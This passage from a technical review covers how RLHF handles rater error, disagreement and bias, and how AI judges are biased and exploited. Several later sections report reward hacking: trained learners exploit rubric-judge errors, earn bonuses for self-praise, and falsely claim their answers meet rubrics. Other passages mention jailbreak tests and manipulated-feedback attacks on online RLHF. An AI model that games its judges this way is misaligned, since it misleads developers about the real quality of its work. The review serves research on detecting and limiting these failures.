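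The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, not a significant difference. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, meaning that people noticed evidence for the answer they already believed and became more confident in the whole answer because of it.

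Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 failed on questions where the material online is itself misleading, so even an open-minded search would favour the wrong answer. Testing this would require a sizeable group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. The study included only ten such people, who scored 73% on average. Their scores varied much more than those of the people who had seen the answers, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 to 6. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

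This is only suggestive with so few people, but it is what we would expect if most of the 106 were following the same source. Feedback from raters who mostly follow the model adds little information beyond what the model's answers already contain. One precaution is to collect some judgements before raters see the model's answer, though this is possible only when the task is to solve a problem rather than assess a piece of writing.

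### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a rater's judgements may also shift with her state. Someone who has spent weeks on distressing material might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and intense emotional validation. If $s$ is a rater's state, they write the probability in the pooled data as an average over states:

$$\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid s)-r(x,y'\mid s)\big)\big]$$

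If raters' temporary states affect their judgements independently and in no consistent direction, the effects average out like random error. But if strain is common and consistently pushes judgements one way, averaging doesn't remove the effect, even when raters are strained independently of each other. Suppose rested raters choose the more validating of two answers half the time, strained raters choose it 70% of the time, and a quarter of all judgements come from strained raters. Overall, raters will choose the more validating answer about 55% of the time, however many raters there are. Shared working conditions could add to the problem by correlating raters' errors, so that each further judgement adds less information.

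Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and report no results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and less from people who compare chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs, so strain could carry over from one to the other. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they seldom record what a rater had seen earlier, how long she had been working or when she last took a break. A company that employs raters could test this more directly by giving the same people matched sets of comparisons before and after a shift of moderation work, while another group does neutral work between the two sets.

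## Combining many raters who disagree

Raters who share a bias can all agree and still be wrong. When raters disagree, some may have made mistakes, or they may want different things. Their answers often don't show which, but the learner should respond differently in each case. It should discount the answer of a rater who misreads a dosage, but if a rater is offended by a joke that most people enjoy, outvoting her doesn't show that she was mistaken.

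### Disagreement as error

The simplest way to combine several labels for one item is a majority vote. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that this implicitly assumes raters are equally reliable and make independent errors.

Dawid and Skene dropped the assumption of equal reliability in 1979. They wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Their model gives each rater $m$ a confusion matrix $A_m$, a table of how often she gives each label for each true label. A doctor might miss 30% of ill patients, for example, but wrongly diagnose only 5% of healthy ones. The model still assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. If $d(k)$ is how common label $k$ is and $k_m$ is the label that rater $m$ gave, then

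$$P(\text{truth}=k\mid\text{answers})\;\propto\;d(k)\prod_m A_m(k_m,k)$$

Suppose labels A and B are equally likely beforehand, and a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A while two raters who are right 60% of the time choose B. If the correct label is A, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B and has a probability of 0.8, although the majority chose B. Six of the weaker raters would all have to choose B to outweigh the good one.

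In practice, nobody knows the error rates in advance. The Dawid-Skene method starts from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of every label, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The final estimates can fall short of the best solution, so the starting guess matters.

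It may seem odd that a method can find out who is reliable without an answer key. The information comes from how often raters agree. If each rater $i$ has a single accuracy $p_i$, and $a_{ij}$ is how often raters $i$ and $j$ agree on questions with two possible answers, then

$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

The good rater above agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2p_1-1)^2=0.64$, so the good rater's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. An accuracy of 0.1 would mean that all three raters are wrong more often than right, but it would produce the same rates of agreement. Engineers rule it out by assuming that raters are usually right, much as they assume a positive rationality coefficient. With only two raters, there would be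 one equation for two unknown accuracies. Ibrahim and colleagues report that three raters who label enough of the same items are also enough to determine full confusion matrices, under mild conditions and up to a swap of the labels.

They also compare error rates on three datasets labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk:

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
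| Text retrieval | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

A poorly suited rater model can be worse than none. One method in the same comparison, which gives each rater a single accuracy and needs every rater to label every item, mislabeled 49% of the textual entailment items.

Chen and colleagues extended the idea to comparisons in 2013 with a model called Crowd-BT. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes how it adds a number $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1 to the Bradley-Terry formula for each rater $k$:

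$$P_k(A\succ B)=\eta_k\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

A rater with $\eta_k=1$ follows the usual formula, one with 0.5 picks at random, and one with 0 tends to pick the worse answer. If a rater with $\eta_k=1$ would pick the better answer 88% of the time, one with 0.8 picks it 73% of the time, and never more than 80%, however easy the pair. Other models give each rater her own rationality coefficient, so that even a poor rater gets very easy pairs right. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares methods of both types and explains that a rater with a very low coefficient contributes nearly random comparisons, which have little effect on the model.

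All these methods assume one correct ranking. Suppose 60% of raters want short answers, 40% want long ones, and the two groups disagree about every pair. Crowd-BT fits these votes best by giving one group $\eta=1$ and the other $\eta=0$. If fitting starts from the majority's view, the model counts every vote for a long answer as further evidence that short answers are better.

### Disagreement as a difference in values

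The standard RLHF loss doesn't single out any rater as unreliable, but it still combines everyone's preferences into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this score represents. They use "hidden context" to mean information that affects the feedback but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she was following.

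In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on users' comparisons of its answers, so it learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but some low-income students miss information they need to afford college.

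For each answer, take the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, and average this share over all $N$ possible answers:

$$\text{Borda}(A)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{B}P(A\succ B)$$

The Borda count is a well-known voting rule that ranks answers by how many comparisons they win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the standard loss produces the same ranking. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score the model gives an answer, so answers with more wins get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

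Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. If each rater picks the answer she gains more from, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But the average gain from A is only 0.6, compared with 4 from B.

More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. If the second group gained only 1 from B, the votes would be the same, but A would have the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such data.

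If the raters make errors, their errors can reveal some of the difference in strength. Boltzmann-rational raters with a coefficient of 1 would pick A 73% of the time in the first group and almost never in the second. A would then win only 44% of comparisons, and B would get the higher score. With a coefficient of 3, A would win 57% and get the higher score again. The choice between A and B can therefore depend on how carefully raters click, which is not a good reason to prefer either.

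Pooling does no harm when hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for some unusual distributions, the reward model ranks answers by their average value if the deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because income affects opinions about some answers far more than others.

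Averaging requires a common scale for different people's gains, so the average isn't automatically the right target. Engineers could ask raters for scores instead of comparisons, and a reward model fitted by squared error would learn the average score. But raters who freely use the ends of the scale would then have more influence than cautious ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

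With three or more answers, the Borda count can also differ from majority opinion. Suppose there is an answer C that everyone likes less than B, but that the 40% like more than A. The majority still prefers A to either alternative, but B has the highest Borda count.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
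| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score because it always beats C. Voting theorists call an option like A, which beats every other option head-to-head, a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over such an option. In RLHF, the best-scoring answer can therefore depend on which other answers engineers include in the comparisons. The survey also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that the voting analogy is limited because elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of related answers and changes while engineers are still collecting data.

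### Models that keep the disagreement

Engineers can also train reward models that preserve some of the disagreement. The main approaches need different information about the raters:

| Approach | What engineers need to know | Treatment of a contested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Nothing about individual raters | A range of scores |
| Group or personal | Each rater's group or identity | A score for each group or rater |
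| Jury | Identities, groups and a chosen mix of jurors | One verdict that depends on the mix |

A distributional reward model gives each answer a spread of possible scores. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

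where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it can remain even with unlimited comparisons. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters judged half of its comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data gets no label for which criterion was used. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The risk-averse versions score an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this is $\mu-2.33s$, so an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores below one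 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
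| List of scores, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did better than the standard one only when the researchers used the spread in scores to make them risk-averse. The models could also be used to detect that information was missing from the combined data. In the mean-and-spread version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on both together. Siththaranjan and colleagues evaluated only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

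Risk aversion suits this problem because the contested answers are harmful, but it could make the Pell Grant case worse. Suppose information about the grants is worth 10 to a fifth of students and −1 to the rest, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The information is worth 1.2 on average, but a risk-averse model leaves it out to avoid the risk of −1. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although a single rater compares both answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions their method estimates the true distribution.

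If engineers know who gave each judgement, they can make the rater's identity an input to the reward model. A personal reward model could then give short answers to people who want them and long answers to the others. In a review, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a finding by Davani and colleagues that models which preserve individual raters' views can outperform majority votes on subjective tasks. But personal scores don't settle what a system should do when one decision applies to everyone, such as whether to remove a public comment.

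Group models need less data per person. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority to groups whose preferences the model fits worse, as measured by cumulative loss. This could give low-income students more influence over the admissions chatbot. It could also give extra influence to a group whose labels are merely noisy, because noisy labels are hard to fit too.

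Jury learning has practitioners choose explicitly whose views count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new example. A practitioner then decides how many jury seats each group gets. The system repeatedly fills the seats with raters from those groups, predicts their labels, averages them within each jury, and takes the median of the averages.

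Suppose one group would rate a comment 1 for toxicity and another would rate it 4. A jury with six seats for the first group and four for the second averages 2.2, while a jury with three seats for the first and seven for the second averages 3.1. The method doesn't determine which mix is right. Coyne quotes Gordon and colleagues as saying that no classifier can make every user happy, so "we have to make a choice". The result also depends on the predictions of individual labels, which are based on little data when a rater has labelled only a few examples.

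### What gets harder in large panels

Large datasets often contain many raters with few answers each, which makes it hard to tell good raters from lucky ones. A rater who is right 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting all of five questions right, so among 1,000 such raters, about 78 would have perfect scores. The problem is worse for models that use full confusion matrices, because they have more numbers to estimate for each rater. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) observes that the Dawid-Skene model can overfit and proposes variants to address this.

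A Bayesian model can make estimates based on only a few answers more reliable by starting with an expectation about raters in general. If this expectation counts as much as ten earlier answers with seven correct, a rater who gets her first five right has an estimated accuracy of 80% (12 of 15) rather than 100%. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies a Bayesian approach to comparisons and estimates each rater's quality separately.

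All of this requires a record of who gave which answer, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include one. Without it, we can't tell whether a 60–40 split comes from two groups with firm and opposite views or from raters who all waver and pick A 60% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two, because raters with firm views would always repeat their first answer, while wavering raters would do so only 52% of the time. A stable answer can still be a mistake if the rater has a lasting misconception.

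#### Shared conditions and shared bias

Raters may also have the same training, employer or working conditions. Suppose each of $n$ raters gives an answer a mark equal to its true value plus a shared bias $b$ and an individual error with standard deviation $s$. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected squared error of the average mark is

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

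The second term is what an independent panel of the following size would produce:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

One hundred raters with a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$ have an effective panel size of 4.8, so they provide about as much information as five independent raters. With 1,000 raters, the effective size is still just under 5, because it cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

Spreading the work over many separate groups helps. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, are worth about 48 independent raters. In groups of ten, with the same correlation, they would be worth about 526. The correlation is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured it among RLHF raters.

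Adding raters to a panel doesn't reduce their shared bias $b$. If $b$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 1, independent raters have an expected squared error of 0.26 with a panel of 100 and 0.2501 with a panel of 10,000. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the bias, since a shared bias can make them agree more.

Correlated errors also mislead methods that estimate reliability from agreement. Suppose the two weaker raters in the first example copy each other's answers. They now always agree, while each still agrees with the good rater 58% of the time. The same equations then give the copying pair an accuracy of 100% and the good rater 58%. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a remedy that first groups raters whose answers are correlated and estimates one combined answer per group. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, this worked better than ignoring the groups.

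#### Strategic and hostile raters

Raters who know how a company will use their answers may have a reason to misreport them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a known weakness of the Borda count. In the example with three answers, B won with an average of 70%, although most raters liked A best. If everyone in that majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of the majority misreported in this way.

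Some raters may want to damage the system rather than improve their own outcome. Yang, Lyu and colleagues show in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that manipulated comparisons can steer a system that learns as feedback arrives towards a worse policy. Their proposed defence is guaranteed to work only against attackers with a limited budget. Filtering out raters who often disagree with the rest would also remove honest people with minority views.

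### Choosing whom to ask

A learner can also choose which rater to consult. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies this for Boltzmann-rational raters, called teachers, whose rationality coefficients are known in advance. Freedman and others removed that requirement in *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023). Their method estimates each teacher's coefficient and weighs how informative her answer is likely to be against the cost of asking her. They applied it to a vaccine-testing problem.

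An expert rater can be worth paying far more than a less accurate one. If raters make independent errors, a majority vote of about 40 raters who are each 60% accurate is as accurate as one rater who is 90% accurate. If the weaker raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, no number of them will match the expert.

A less reliable rater can be more informative, however, because a learner needs some mistakes to judge how large a gap in value is. A rater with a coefficient of 5 picks the better option more than 99% of the time whether the gap is 1 or 2, so the learner could distinguish the two cases much sooner with a rater whose coefficient is 1.

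Freedman and others attribute differences between teachers to how rational each one is, rather than to hidden context that could take any form. This makes sense if the teachers share a goal and some are better at judging what serves it. If they have different goals, a learner that mostly queries the teachers it rates as rational may be selecting whose goals to follow.

### Whether to correct disagreement at all

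Coyne argues that the right way to handle disagreement depends on why a company is asking raters in the first place. He distinguishes three roles:

- Under extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.
- Under evidence, raters help designers find out something, which may be a fact or what a community thinks. Designers who disagree have a reason to reconsider their own belief.
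- Under authority, raters have some right to decide because they represent the people affected. Their decision gives designers a reason to act even if it doesn't change their minds.

The roles lead to different treatment of the same 60–40 split. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to his examples:

| Question | Role of raters | What to do with the split |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Estimate the correct answer |
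| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? | Evidence about community standards | Record the 60–40 split itself |
| Should the model say who won a disputed election, or decline to answer? | Authority | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | Follow the designers' preference |

Dawid-Skene suits the question about the dose because it has a correct answer that some raters are more likely to know. For the question about the song, the method would estimate a true label that doesn't exist and might give less weight to the people who take offence. Screening raters by how often they agree with the designers makes sense under extension but defeats the purpose of authority, which depends on raters being independent and representative.

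Coyne finds all three roles in published work. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened contractors partly by how well the contractors' labels matched their own. The Anthropic researchers who collected HH-RLHF mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classifies as evidence. He classifies jury learning as authority.

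Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. A rater told to ensure answers are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, her own judgement or community standards. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters often agree so little. If so, some of the disagreement arises because raters have answered different questions, rather than from error or a difference in values. Clearer instructions would then reduce it, though Coyne says researchers still need to test how much instructions affect raters' judgements.

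He recommends splitting feedback into separate qualities, such as accuracy and tone, and choosing raters, instructions and a way to combine answers for each. This costs more than a single process and doesn't settle how much weight each quality should get when they conflict. Pooled training already sets such weights implicitly. In HH-RLHF, for example, the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contains.

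## Raters that are themselves AI models

Paying people to rate every quality of an answer separately is expensive. Developers can do this cheaply with a model judge, an AI model used as a rater. The developer sends the judge a prompt containing instructions, the user's question and one or more answers, and the judge returns a score or a verdict such as "A is better".

Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular question. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer warns about a certain drug interaction. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion $k$, so that $s_k$ is 1 or 0, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

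$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If the drug interaction has a weight of 3 and advice on when to see a doctor has a weight of 1, an answer that covers only the interaction scores 0.75.

Model judges can do several of the jobs of human raters. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge picks the better of two answers, and developers train on its choices as they would on human ones. An early example is Constitutional AI, in which Bai and colleagues gave the judge written principles to apply. In rubric-based training, the judge scores the learner's answers directly at every step. Developers also use judges to evaluate finished models.

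### What judges do well

The obvious attraction of AI raters is their low price. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The judge had to grade all 16 answers that the learner wrote to each prompt, which would be impractical for people.

Feedback from AI raters can also be about as useful as human feedback. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a summarisation model trained with RLAIF that won 53% of comparisons against one trained with RLHF, and attributes the result to the consistency of AI labels. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that people had no significant preference between the two methods for summaries or helpful dialogue. According to *AI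 Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), RLAIF worked even when the judge and the learner started out as the same model.

When applying detailed criteria, strong AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found this for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on medical and science questions. Agreement is lower for general chat. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of users' votes between two chatbot answers, though some of the mismatch must come from users' differing tastes.

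AI judges also have time to read everything, unlike the hurried human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task, who were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the best of nine judges was right on 95.5% of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known correct choices. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but an AI judge would have a clear advantage wherever people's main problem is lack of time.

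### Errors that repeat

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simple rater model for judges:

$$\text{score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}$$

Human raters have biases too, but different people have partly different ones, so averaging over a large group cancels some of them out. Asking one AI judge the same question 100 times averages out only the noise in its answers. If the errors in those answers have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the formula for effective panel size shows that the 100 answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

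The judge's prompt is another source of shared error. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first affects the entire dataset, while a human rater with the same bias affects only her own labels. A judge may also share training data or even weights with the learner, which makes it likely to miss the learner's mistakes.

#### Order

Suppose being listed first adds $p$ to the log odds that a judge picks an answer. If A is better than B by $g$, the judge picks A with probability $\sigma(g+p)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(g-p)$ when it comes second. With $g=0.2$ and $p=0.5$, these probabilities are 67% and 43%, so the judge is more likely to pick whichever answer comes first.

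*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the effect of order at up to 10–15 percentage points. It recommends judging every pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judgments and loses information about close pairs, but the two log odds average to exactly $g$, so a constant preference for one position cancels out. Telling the judge to ignore the order requires only one judgment per pair but is less reliable. All nine of Kohli's judges still leaned towards the same position after being told this.

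#### Length

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared each answer with an expanded version and scored how much each judge favoured the longer one, with zero meaning no preference.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 still preferred complete answers to truncated ones, so they were penalising filler rather than length. A length correction fitted to one judge could therefore distort another judge's scores. For instance, subtracting Llama's length preference from Claude's scores would teach a learner to leave out content.

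*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that also read images showed more bias from length than from order. Length can also distort measurements of other biases because, for example, answers with more specific details are usually longer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore tested for other biases using only pairs of answers without a large difference in length.

#### Similar models

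A judge may favour its own answers, and developers often try to avoid this by using a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough. They put 8,707 hard questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. Nine judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. The multiple-choice answers provided each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge:

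$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If a model and a judge agree on 70% of questions and chance agreement is 50%, their similarity is 0.4.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple choice, with 51% right against 41%.

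Shared mistakes would produce this pattern without any favouritism. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, the model is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 16%. They are then both right on 56%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, the judge marks 56% + 9.6% = 65.6% of the model's answers as correct, although only 60% are. A model better than the judge has the opposite problem, since it gets no credit for right answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

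The 60% figure for shared wrong answers is realistic. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models from a set of 71 on multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing between the wrong options would have produced one third. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42% and the chance level was 13%. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models in general.

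Training data can also make a learner similar to its judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that a judge favours learners trained on text written by the judge itself, by an ancestor or descendant of it, or by another model in its family. A developer who buys synthetic training data may not know which model wrote it, so can't easily rule out this bias.

### Training against a fixed judge

An AI judge's biases matter more once a learner trains on its scores, because the learner can over-optimise those scores just as it can over-optimise a learned reward.

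Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to other medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. The scores the stronger judge gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

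If the stronger judge were only stricter by a constant amount, its curve would be lower but have the same shape. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the learner's answers change, and their test alone can't rule this out.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked which credit was wrong by comparing training judges with their three frontier models, which served as reference judges. They trained learners against either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started crediting and calculated the share that all three reference judges rejected.

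| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with reference judges before training | Wrong share of new credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise with GPT-4o-mini could have occurred even if the judge erred as often as before, because the judge's errors account for more of a learner's new credit as it runs out of real improvements. But the learner was clearly still gaining reward from those errors, and in medicine its score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and then declined.

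The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it was merely on the right topic.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids the need for a better judge by adding a known bias. Wang and colleagues raised a judge's score by 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen superficial feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout or self-praise, and used the score without the bonus to measure quality. In six of eight settings, the learner exploited the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. On the health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise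 lowered it to 36.1.

The learner found the bonus sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers early in training. In those cases, it earned extra reward for the feature while learning the task. The researchers suspect that the learner rarely produced the feature in the two settings where no exploitation appeared. This matches the theory for sycophancy, in which amplification also depends on how often the base model shows the behaviour. The explanation is tentative, though, because there were only six cases of exploitation.

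*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a learner that increasingly claimed its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation the rubric required. The original judge gave the answers a mean score of 0.83. A second grading, with instructions to find supporting text in the answer, lowered the mean to 0.42.

#### When the rubric is the problem

A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues had their reference judges compare the medical learner trained against GPT-OSS-120B with the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much wordier and less accurate.

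About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% on things it should avoid, such as false statements. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A developer who reads a high score as "this is a good answer" is wrong about what the judge was asked as well as what it found, because the judge mainly checked that certain items were present.

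*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training starts. Yang and colleagues instead ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Scores on science still fell by more than 16 points from their peak, so the method slows exploitation but does not prevent it.

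### Correcting a pass rate

For evaluation, a developer can measure a judge's errors and correct for them. Suppose each answer is either good or bad according to careful human labels. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The rate at which it passes answers is then

$$\text{observed}=\text{true}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

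and solving for the true pass rate gives

$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. The correction works only if the judge is better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

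With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an observed rate of 0.70 means a true rate of 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. Suppose training then raises the observed rate to 0.80, partly because the learner has found ways to make bad answers pass, and specificity has fallen to 0.5.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Corrected with the old specificity | 0.71 | 0.86 |
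| True pass rate | 0.71 | 0.75 |

A developer who keeps using the old correction reports an improvement of 14 points when the real one is under 4. If specificity had fallen below 0.45, the learner would have got worse.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the share of good answers changes, so a developer can calibrate on one dataset and test on another. This assumes that the judge is equally likely to pass a good answer in both datasets, and equally likely to pass a bad one. Training against the judge breaks this assumption because it shifts the learner's bad answers towards those the judge passes. Using the judge only to choose between versions of the learner can have the same effect. The developer therefore has to recalibrate on the learner's current outputs, with new human labels.

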